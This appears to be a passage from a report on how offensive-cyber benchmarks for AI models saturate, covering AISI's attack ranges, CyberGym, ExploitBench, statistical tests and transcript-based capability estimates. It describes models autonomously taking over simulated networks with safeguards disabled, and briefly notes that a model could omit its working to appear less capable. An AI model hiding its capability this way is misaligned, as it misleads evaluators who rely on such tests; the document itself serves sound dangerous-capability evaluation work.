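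That spring, the expert-level tasks still distinguished between models. Gentic news reported in *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds* that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. The Mythos Preview score is about four points lower than the one AISI had published. AISI's scores average five runs, so the gap could be due to chance, or to a change in the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were too close to rank, but both were clearly ahead of the other two. Newer models have probably scored closer to the maximum since then.

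CyberGym, released in June 2025, tests models on real software instead of puzzles. Each of its 1,507 tasks is based on a known flaw in an open-source project. The model gets a general description of the flaw and has to reproduce it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 0.83 for Mythos Preview, 0.67 for Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Sonnet 4.6, and said CyberGym reflected ability better than capture-the-flag tasks.

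These scores don't show that CyberGym is saturated, although people sometimes list it among the saturated tests. Because it has 1,507 tasks, chance moves a score by only about one point, so the test easily separated Mythos Preview from Opus 4.6. The highest achievable score may well be below 100%, since some of the real flaws the tasks are based on are probably poorly described or impossible to reproduce as described. If the maximum were 90%, Mythos Preview would have been seven points short of it in April. Several stronger models have come out since, and CyberGym may now be close to saturation.

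Anthropic also made a test out of Firefox 147, a superseded version of the web browser. The test gives the model 50 groups of known crashes and runs five trials on each, 250 in all. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models, but almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since patched, so for that model the 250 trials amounted to little more than two test items. When Anthropic reran the test without those flaws, Mythos Preview still came out ahead, and Sonnet 4.6 did better than it had with them. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had spent its effort on the two flaws because they looked promising, but couldn't exploit them.

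### Attacks on whole networks

Even an expert-level task tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI built two simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test multi-step attacks. The Last Ones imitates a 32-step attack on a company, and Cooling Tower imitates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The human baseline for The Last Ones is rough, since AISI has estimated that it would take an expert 14 hours in one case and 20 in another.

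Because AISI counts the steps a model completes, The Last Ones was informative long before any model finished it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The best single run completed 22 steps.

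In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's 32-step hacking test, AISI reported. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a news report on AISI's results. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the model had improved. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. Reports on GPT-5.5 also differ slightly, with one giving 2 successes in 10 attempts and another giving 3.

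Mythos Preview at first failed the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so it was not really tested on the industrial part. AISI therefore cautioned against taking the failure as evidence that the model could not attack industrial systems. The later version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run network, because nobody defends them and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the strongest models from one another, and it began building harder ones.

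### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, the hardest of the new ranges, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

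AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. AISI wrote in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that its aim was to test whether a model could find its own way through a network whose security design had passed a review. A failure on Zero Energy is therefore harder to interpret than one on Cybench, where a solution script proved that each task was possible. If every model had failed Zero Energy, the reason might have been that the network was secure.

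The network has three separate parts, for corporate, management and research systems. A model started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI gave it that goal and no further guidance.

An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs AISI gave it between 10 and 13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released the model, Constantin reports. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, never solved it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

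Success rates on Zero Energy completely separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors but cannot rank the two newer models. One succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 78% upward. The other succeeded in all eleven, which is compatible with almost the same rates. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

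*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest list of the results' many caveats. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right condition for measuring what a model can do. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use.

The lack of a security team matters more. The machines ran automated protection, but no human or AI was looking for an intruder or responding to one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a real team some chance to notice. AISI had also turned off certain Windows protections that did not work well in a simulated network, and the systems lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onward.

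The range also had a misconfigured router, which let a model reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. The designers had meant that stage as an obstacle, and the test can't show whether the models would have got past it. The comparison between models is more reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut available and still failed. If AISI repairs the router, new scores will not be comparable with the November scores.

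Other differences from real networks could raise or lower the result. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services and cloud security tools. It also has no real users and none of the neglected old systems that let intruders into many companies. AISI adds that better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

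The results still show that two models can, without human help, take over a small and fairly well-secured network that nobody is watching. Constantin reports that AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. The finding doesn't extend to networks with active defenders. AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test other companies' models later.

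### How long each test lasted

In the table below, a set of tasks counts as beaten when a tester first calls it saturated and the scores support that. A range counts as beaten when a model first completes it, which is a looser standard. For example, The Last Ones could still distinguish between models after one had completed it, because most attempts continued to fail.

| Test | Released or first used | First beaten | Useful life |
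|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | February 2026, by Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 months |
| CyberGym | June 2025 | Not by April 2026 (best score 0.83) | At least 10 months |
| AISI expert-level tasks | Private suite | Not by April 2026 (best score 73%) | – |
| The Last Ones | First results published February to April 2026 | April 2026, by Claude Mythos Preview | 2 months at most |
| Cooling Tower | First results published February to April 2026 | Later in 2026, by a newer Mythos Preview | Under 10 months |
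| Zero Energy | November 2026 | November 2026, by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | None |

Cybench lasted 18 months, The Last Ones two months at most, and Zero Energy no time at all. These three cases are only weak evidence of a steep decline, because three different lifetimes would fall in descending order by chance one time in six.

The table also exaggerates the decline because it counts only tests whose useful life has ended. A test from 2026 can count by December 2026 only if its life was short, and one that lasts two years will not count until 2028. CyberGym and the expert-level tasks were still useful when Anthropic and AISI last reported on them. Results on newer tests are mixed. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but Irregular found that it solved none of the hardest challenges in FrontierCyber.

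The starting dates are also uncertain. AISI may have used The Last Ones privately before it published any results. If it had been running the range since August 2024, when the oldest model in its comparison came out, the useful life would be 20 months, longer than Cybench's. Useful life has not declined steadily among the biology tests either. LAB-Bench lasted about 11 months from July 2024, while the newer Virology Capabilities Test has separated models for 20 months.

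Tests of whole-network attacks are probably staying useful for less time, and Zero Energy is better evidence of this than the trend in the table. Its builders knew how quickly models had been improving and set out to make it much harder than previous ranges. OpenAI's leading model in July could not break into the network at all, but its September model broke in every time. This evidence does not show whether hacking tests in general are also becoming outdated faster. The two OpenAI models came out about two months apart and the range took five months to make, so a team starting a similar range now would have to design it for models two or three releases ahead.

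## How to judge whether a test can still tell models apart

If a hard hacking range takes five months to build, its maintainers need to know well in advance when the current one will stop telling models apart. The top score alone is a poor guide, because a test may have almost no headroom left when the best model scores 81%, and scores of 20% for every model may mostly reflect how little the testers spent. Three checks settle most cases. The maintainer finds the highest score a model could actually get, makes sure that low scores reflect what the models can do, and then tests whether the top models differ by more than chance. The statistical test comes last because it assumes the scores are valid.

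### The true ceiling

The best place to look for faulty items is among those that every strong model fails. Some of these are simply hard, and they are the most valuable items in the test. Others have a wrong answer key, a broken file or a marking program that rejects correct answers, and a model can get them right only by luck.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix reported problems in real software, shows how much faulty items can matter. The best score had crept up from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were to blame. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests, which rejected working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, which puts the ceiling near 84%. The best model therefore had about three points of headroom, although its score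 suggested nineteen. (The ceiling is approximate, because a model can sometimes pass a faulty task, for instance if it saw the original fix in training.)

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test that OpenAI had recommended instead, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since audited that test too, this time with a pipeline that examined the models' attempts, failure traces and task details and flagged likely faults. Automating the first pass in this way makes it practical for a maintainer to repeat the audit with each new generation of models.

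For a hazard test, the audit could start with every item that the three strongest models fail on all their attempts. Two experts who did not write the item would try it without seeing the key, or, for a capture-the-flag task, an engineer would rerun the solution script. The maintainer would then repair or withdraw faulty items, rescore every model, and keep sound but unsolved items. The maintainer would also need to check a sample of the items that models pass, because some faults raise scores, like the variable name that gave away the answer in OpenAI's protein test.

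CyberGym, the test with 1,507 real software flaws, has probably been close to its ceiling since April. Several companies now claim more than 90% on the version that most of the industry reports, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by depthfirst, a security company with its own private tests. depthfirst found that the benchmark itself caused some of the remaining failures. In some cases the model triggered a different bug from the expected one, and in others the description of the flaw did not match the fix. depthfirst doesn't count the faulty tasks, so the ceiling is still a guess, but it concludes that a gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than hacking ability.

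For some tests, the highest achievable score cannot be known. Irregular's FrontierCyber sets 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws, so nobody can be sure that a given challenge can be solved. This does little harm while scores are low and rising. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. But if scores stop rising, the maintainers will not know whether the models have stopped improving or have already solved every challenge that can be solved.

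### Refusals and small budgets

A low score is evidence of low ability only if the model attempted the items and had enough resources to work on them. Refusals are the easier problem to spot, because a tester can compare the raw score with one that counts refusals as correct. If the two scores lead to different verdicts, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on the Gryphon questions, the tester needs to test a version of the model without safeguards.

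Small budgets are harder to notice, because a model that runs out of tokens looks just like one that cannot do the task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint experiment in which AISI and Irregular each gave a subset of their private hacking tasks to models released before and during November 2025, with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI also gave the models a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work so they could keep track of more of it.

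The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow, while the older ones gained less. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. A larger budget can therefore move a model past a threshold even if the model itself hasn't changed.

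The extra tokens are affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's average attempt cost about $10 and its most expensive cost less than $60. Some of Irregular's harder challenges cost nearly $100. At $10 an attempt, ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost $4,000 per model.

To choose a budget, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends looking for the lowest point. That is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but a tester who wants to rule out a capability should test with larger budgets, since a late and expensive success still shows that the model can do the task. If the score is still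 rising at the largest budget, the tester should report that score as a lower bound.

AISI cautions that the finding covers only hacking tasks. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, suggest that some software engineering tasks do not show the same steady gains. The samples were also large enough to show the trend but too small to estimate success rates precisely. Even so, a maintainer who sees several models bunched at a low score should raise the token budget before concluding that the test has stagnated, because the models may all be running out of tokens at about the same point.

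### Do the top models differ by more than chance?

Suppose the audit has shown that all 40 tasks in a benchmark are sound, and the testers gave the models a large token budget. Model A solves 40 tasks and Model B solves 38. The testers still need to know whether A would also beat B on a different set of similar tasks.

One way to answer is to put an interval around each score. The usual textbook formula breaks down at 100%, where it gives a margin of error of zero, so statisticians prefer the Wilson interval near the ends of the scale. For an observed success rate *p̂* on *n* tasks, its limits are

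(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Model A's interval runs from 91.2% to 100% and Model B's from 83.5% to 98.6%. They overlap heavily.

Fisher's exact test gives the chance that two equally good models would produce a result at least this uneven. There were 80 attempts, 40 per model, and two failures. Whichever model had the first failure, 39 of the 79 other attempts belong to that same model. Two equally good models would therefore have both failures fall on one of them about half the time (39/79, or about 0.49).

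If one model solves all 40 tasks in a benchmark, another must fail at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.026). Five failures give *p* = 0.055, so the benchmark cannot separate a model that scores 100% from one that scores 87.5%. Comparing the models task by task makes better use of the data when both fail many of the same tasks, but here it also requires six tasks that only the first model solves.

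Running each task several times averages out luck within a task, so it can show that model A is more reliable than model B on these 40 tasks. But it cannot show that A is better at hacking in general, because every rerun uses the same 40 tasks.

Developers and researchers often skip this step. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, and only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

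Two models may tie on a test because they are equally capable, even if the test has not saturated. AISI's expert-level hacking tasks could not rank GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI judged the two to be at a similar level overall. The same tasks clearly separated both models from GPT-5.4, so they could still detect a difference. A maintainer should also run the benchmark on a pair of models that other tests have already separated. If it cannot separate that pair either, it can probably no longer tell models apart at that level.

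A statistically significant difference can also be meaningless. On CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, a gap between 90% and 95% is about five standard errors, far more than chance would explain. But if depthfirst is right about the faulty tasks, the gap may reflect only which model handles the marking program better, so the audit has to come before the statistics.

### How much each item contributes

The total score conceals how few of the items may be doing any work. If every model solves a task, the task reveals nothing about which model is better, and the same is true if every model fails it. Item response theory makes this precise. In its simplest form, a model with ability *θ* solves an item of difficulty *b* with probability

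*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(*b* − *θ*)).

An item's information measures how precisely one answer estimates *θ*. It equals the curve's squared slope divided by the variance of the answer. This curve's slope is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the variance of a right-or-wrong answer, so the information is *p*(1 − *p*).

An item that a model solves half the time gives 0.25, the maximum. One that it solves 95% of the time gives 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, so it takes about five of these items to equal one solved half the time. At a 99% success rate, it takes about 25. Forty items at 95% give 1.9 in total, slightly less than the 2.0 from eight items at 50%.

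Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For 40 tasks at 95% it is 0.73, and for 40 tasks at 50% it is 0.32. (One unit on this scale takes a model from 50% to 73% on the same item.)

A maintainer can spot saturation earlier from this than from the headline score. When success on typical items goes from 80% to 90%, the score still looks healthy, but the information per item has fallen from 0.16 to 0.09. The calculation has to use each item's own success rate because an average can mislead. If the top models always solve 38 of a benchmark's 40 tasks and never solve the other two, they average 95%, but the benchmark gives no information for telling them apart. More elaborate versions of the theory also allow some items to separate models more sharply than others. Ellison and colleagues found this in biology,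 where a harder subset of tasks was still informative.

Irregular's results on GPT-6 Astra show the effect. On a set of short network-attack tasks, Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, a gap of six points. On CyScenarioBench, where both models scored much nearer the middle of the scale, the gap was 32 points.

Success rates have to come from real attempts, because experts' predictions of difficulty can be wrong. Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty before testing, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard. A maintainer who trusted the labels would have misjudged which challenges were most informative.

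### An index for a whole suite

A suite may contain dozens of benchmarks, and its maintainers need some way to decide which to examine first. Akhtar and colleagues built an index for this purpose, which runs from 0 to 1. It is calculated in four steps:

1. Take the scores of the five best models.
2. Estimate the standard error of the best and the fifth-best score, as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*), where *s* is the score and *m* is an "effective" number of items. By default *m* is the square root of the real number, which stops a few enormous benchmarks from looking impossibly precise.
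3. Divide the gap between the two scores by the standard error of that gap, to get a ratio *R*.
4. Compute the index as *e*^(−*R*²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at a value of 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. Of their 60 benchmarks, 15 had high saturation and 14 had very high saturation, for the total of 29 mentioned earlier.

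The choice of *m* greatly affects the index. Suppose the best model solves all 40 tasks in a benchmark and the fifth-best solves 38. The table gives the index under the default and the two alternatives that Akhtar and colleagues tried.

| Effective number of items | Index | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ignores the size of the test) | 0.95 | Very high |
| 6.3 (square root, the default) | 0.72 | High |
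| 40 (the real number) | 0.12 | Low |

The same five scores can therefore earn almost any label. When Akhtar and colleagues recalculated the index on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks kept their label using the real number of items, 23% ignoring size, and 48% comparing the top three models instead of the top five. The order of the benchmarks barely changed, with rank correlations of about 0.9. So the index is useful for ranking the tests in a suite by how urgently they need attention, but the count of "29 of 60" depends heavily on how the index is calculated.

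The index also doesn't account for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie near the ceiling, but they rarely know where the ceiling is, so they use the best observed score instead. Five models bunched at 40% can therefore get the same rating as five bunched at 95%. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated also results partly from how the index is calculated, because more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower index even if the scores are identical. Using more items is still good advice for anyone designing a hazard test, since many have fewer than a hundred.

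### Time, cost and reliability when scores tie

Testers can often learn more from runs they have already paid for. For example, success rates could not separate the two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but the time and cost of their solves can. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

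These cost and time figures are useful in themselves, because more people can carry out a cheaper, faster attack. They are less reliable as measures of skill, because cost depends on what a developer charges per token and time depends partly on how fast its servers are. Irregular removed the effect of pricing by assuming identical prices per token when it compared GPT-6 Astra's successful runs with GPT-5.6 Sol's, and still found Astra's substantially cheaper. With only 11 or 12 runs per model, the variation between runs matters too, so testers should publish the time and token count of every run along with the median.

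Testers can also estimate how often a model would succeed on a smaller token budget, without new runs if they logged when each success came. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz. If AISI had stopped every run at that point, the success rate would have been about half instead of 100%, and a single task is most informative when the success rate is about half. The estimate is imperfect because a model that knew about the limit might have worked differently.

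AISI already uses a fixed token budget when it estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a stated probability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon for hacking had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. For that estimate, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and required 80% reliability, where many such estimates require only 50%. Both conditions make the test harder without any new tasks. AISI describes time horizons as inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard.

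Reliability can also be scored directly. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, it succeeds on all of *k* independent attempts with probability *p*^*k*. Two models at 95% and 99% look almost the same on pass@1, but their chances of ten successes in a row are 60% and 90%. This makes the difference easier to see but doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to establish it. Telling 95% from 99% with reasonable confidence still takes roughly 280 attempts per model, or seven runs of each of 40 tasks.

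A later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, a long cyber range, in 6 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version finished it in 3 of 10. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of confirming the improvement, and long ranges rarely get that many runs. Counting completed steps helps, but only until models routinely reach the end.

These measures show which of two models does the same work faster, more cheaply or more consistently, but not whether either could do something harder.

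### Reading how the models solved the tasks

A more ambitious idea is to estimate that missing information from transcripts, the full records of what a model wrote and did during a task. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, Britain's AISI and several other institutions, tests whether it is possible to tell from transcripts which of two models is stronger when both answer correctly.

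The researchers simulated saturation with old results so they could check their predictions against answers they already had. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and tried to predict each group's abilities from the group before it. The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, and covered science, mathematics, coding and hacking. The hacking tasks were capture-the-flag challenges from Cybench and InterCode.

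In each field, the researchers called an item saturated if the three strongest older models all solved it. The prediction methods saw only transcripts from saturated items that the new model had also solved, so they could not base their predictions on which answers were right or wrong. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each new model's ability on the remaining, harder items, and compared it with the prediction.

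The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model reads a task and two correct transcripts, then guesses which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. The researchers first test the judge on pairs of older models with known abilities, to measure how strongly its choices track real differences. For example, suppose the judge picks the better of two older models 73% of the time (log odds of about 1) when they are one unit apart. If it then picks a new model over an older one 82% of the time (log odds of about 1.5), the new model is probably about 1.5 units ahead. The final estimate is a weighted average over many such comparisons.

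The table gives each method's mean squared error (lower is better). The baseline assumes that every new model has the average ability of the older models.

| Method | Hacking | Coding | Mathematics | Science | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.39 | 2.14 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Length, wording and number of tool calls | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Numerical summary of the text (embedding) | 1.29 | 1.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
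| Judge scores one transcript from 1 to 10 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the error by a factor of 5.3 overall. Among individual fields, its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in coding and hacking, which is encouraging for maintainers of hacking tests. It also predicted well for models far stronger than any of the older ones.

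However, the baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress, and new models are nearly always better than old ones. The researchers estimate that average hacking ability was about 0.0 for models from early 2025, 0.6 for late 2025 and 1.5 for early 2026. A fairer comparison would have included a forecast that extended the first rise. That forecast would have been about 1.3 for the last group, much closer to the estimated 1.5 than the baseline's 0.6.

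It is also unclear whether the method can rank close rivals, which a maintainer with a tied test most needs. A squared error of 0.26 means a typical prediction is off by about half a unit, and most of the early-2026 models were within half a unit of one another in hacking. The ranking could still be right if the errors all run in the same direction, but the headline result does not show whether they do.

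The method also depends on material that developers often withhold. When the researchers removed the models' written reasoning from the hacking transcripts, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing the record of tool use had a similar effect. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested with their reasoning hidden, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but that test covered only coding, where tool use did not matter. The study used no virology or other biological hazard tests.

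The judge failed most seriously on the first wave of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers reran the experiment for early 2025, calibrating the judge on models that predated this wave. In mathematics, the error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge placed all five between 2.1 and 3.0 units too low. Hiding the reasoning reduced the error by only about half. Over the whole period from early 2024, pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of ten trials in science and mathematics.

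This is the worst way for a hazard test to fail, because testers most need warning about new kinds of models, and the method would have underestimated how capable such a model was.

An example in the study suggests why the judge can go wrong. Two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the answer that included a derivation, without noticing an error in it. The judge seems to have rewarded the appearance of thoroughness. A developer could train a model to write answers that look thorough, and a model could omit its working to appear less capable.

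Reading transcripts can delay the need for new tasks but cannot replace them. The judge has to learn from older models whose abilities the testers already know, and the researchers could measure those abilities only because they had harder items in reserve. Without harder items, a maintainer cannot use the newest models as a reference for the next ones, and has to extrapolate further from an old calibration with each generation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* concludes that current methods are not yet robust enough to changes in how models work.

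Predictions of a new model's strength could still help testers decide which models deserve expensive expert testing in the months between a benchmark's saturation and the arrival of its replacement. A prediction that a model is much stronger than its predecessors would justify a closer look, but a reassuring prediction should not count as evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. To be able to make these predictions later, testers need to save complete transcripts from every run now, including the model's reasoning wherever developers will share it.

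## How to replace exhausted tasks with harder and newer ones

Maintainers can get new tasks in five ways. They can have experts write harder tasks, join short tasks into longer ones, base tasks on events after the models' training data ends, use software to generate variants of old tasks, or give models real targets that nobody yet knows how to break into. The choice depends on why the old test stopped working, because the new tasks must be harder if models have become more capable and newer if models have seen the answers.

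A new test can still be too easy. In September 2026 OpenAI worried that models had seen the flaws behind older hacking tests, so it also ran GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, a new test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, which leaves little room to measure improvement in the next model.

### Harder items and longer tasks

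Items written by experts give a maintainer the most control, because the author knows the answer and other experts can check it and supply a human baseline. But authors are hard to find, because few people could write questions harder than those in SecureBio's World-Class Biology, where models already outscore the experts.

A shortcut is to keep only the items that current models fail. OpenAI did something similar when its tests of how safely models respond to harmful requests became relatively saturated, building new tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Choosing items this way guarantees room for improvement, but it can make the next model look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 items, and the maintainer keeps the 70 or so that it fails. Its recorded score on those items is zero, yet on a second try it would solve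 about 30% of them. A new model that scored 30% would seem much better than the old one when it was no better. The maintainer can avoid this by running the older model again on the chosen items and publishing the second score.

Joining short tasks into a long one, as in AISI's cyber ranges, can restore headroom for a while. When Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* introduced a suite of long scenarios, no model the company had tested could solve any of them. Irregular later found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, its benchmark of this kind. Ten scenarios is also a small set, and adding more is slow (AISI's Zero Energy range took five months).

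Making a task longer doesn't always make it harder for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so a maintainer who doubles the length of a ten-minute task may make it hardly any more difficult. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger step for a model than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both multiply the human time by ten.

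### Renewal by date: ExploitBench

Tasks based on recent events protect against memorised answers, because a model cannot have learned about events that happened after its training data was collected. The clearest recent example is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. Its original version uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each task gives the model a description of one flaw and the change that fixed it, and the model has up to 300 turns to build a working attack. A program checks 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control, so a model that gets only halfway still earns partial credit.

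In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took full control on 18 of the 41 flaws, counting the best of three runs. None of the eight publicly available models did so on any flaw in the main condition. Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

OpenAI then built a second version from newer flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives "contamination concerns" as the reason. OpenAI's launch page for Astra has both sets of scores:

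| | Original | OpenAI's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41, reported in 2024 or later | 20, from June to August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

The rebuild restored a lot of headroom, but with only 20 flaws, the margin of error on Astra's 39.0% could be as much as 21 points either way. Sol's score of 5.5% also understates what it can do. OpenAI attributes that score to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% with looser limits.

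Contamination could well explain some of the 61-point drop in Astra's score, but not necessarily all of it. Most of the original flaws had been public for months or years, and Lee and Brumley published their code, test environments and the public models' transcripts, all of which a later model could have trained on.

But the tasks differ in other ways. Astra's perfect score shows that a model can solve all 41 original tasks, whereas OpenAI warns that some of the 20 new flaws may not permit a full attack under the test's rules. If five did not, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra would have achieved about half of that. The rebuild also includes official releases of Chrome, while the original ran builds of the V8 engine alone. The mix of flaws matters too, at least for weaker models. In Lee and Brumley's tests, the public models got much further on one type of flaw than on another,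 and a set of 20 could easily contain more of the harder type.

The scoring rule may also account for part of the drop. The three scores on the rebuild are whole numbers out of 200, which is consistent with averaging ten runs on each of 20 flaws. Lee and Brumley's headline results use the best of three runs. A model that succeeds in 39% of single runs would succeed at least once in three runs on at most 77% of the flaws (1 − 0.61³). If OpenAI used the best-of-three rule on the original, the change in scoring alone could explain up to 38 points of the 61-point drop.

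These scores don't show how much of the drop reflects contamination. Separating contamination from difficulty requires testing an older model whose training data ended before the original flaws became public. Both sets of flaws are new to that model, so any difference in its scores reflects difficulty alone. Comparing Astra with Sol doesn't help, because both may have been trained on the original flaws.

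Suppose the older model succeeds on 40% of the original tasks and 25% of the new ones. Its odds of success are then twice as high on the original tasks (2 to 3) as on the new ones (1 to 3). Suppose a newer model succeeds on 50% of the new tasks, which is odds of 1 to 1. If it had seen neither set, its odds on the original tasks should be about 2 to 1, or 67%. If it actually scores 90% on them, then 17 points of the 40-point gap between its two scores reflect the difference in difficulty, and the other 23 probably reflect contamination.

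Older models rarely complete an attack, and a score of zero on both sets gives no information. Partial credit solves this problem. Almost none of the eight public models Lee and Brumley tested got past the middle of the 16 steps, but the number of flaws on which they got that far ranged from 0 to 16. A model trained before any of the 2024 flaws became public may be too weak to earn even partial credit. In that case, testers could use several models with different training cut-offs and look for a drop in each model's success on flaws that became public after its own cut-off. A drop caused by contamination should shift with the cut-off, whereas harder flaws should lower every model's success regardless of its cut-off.

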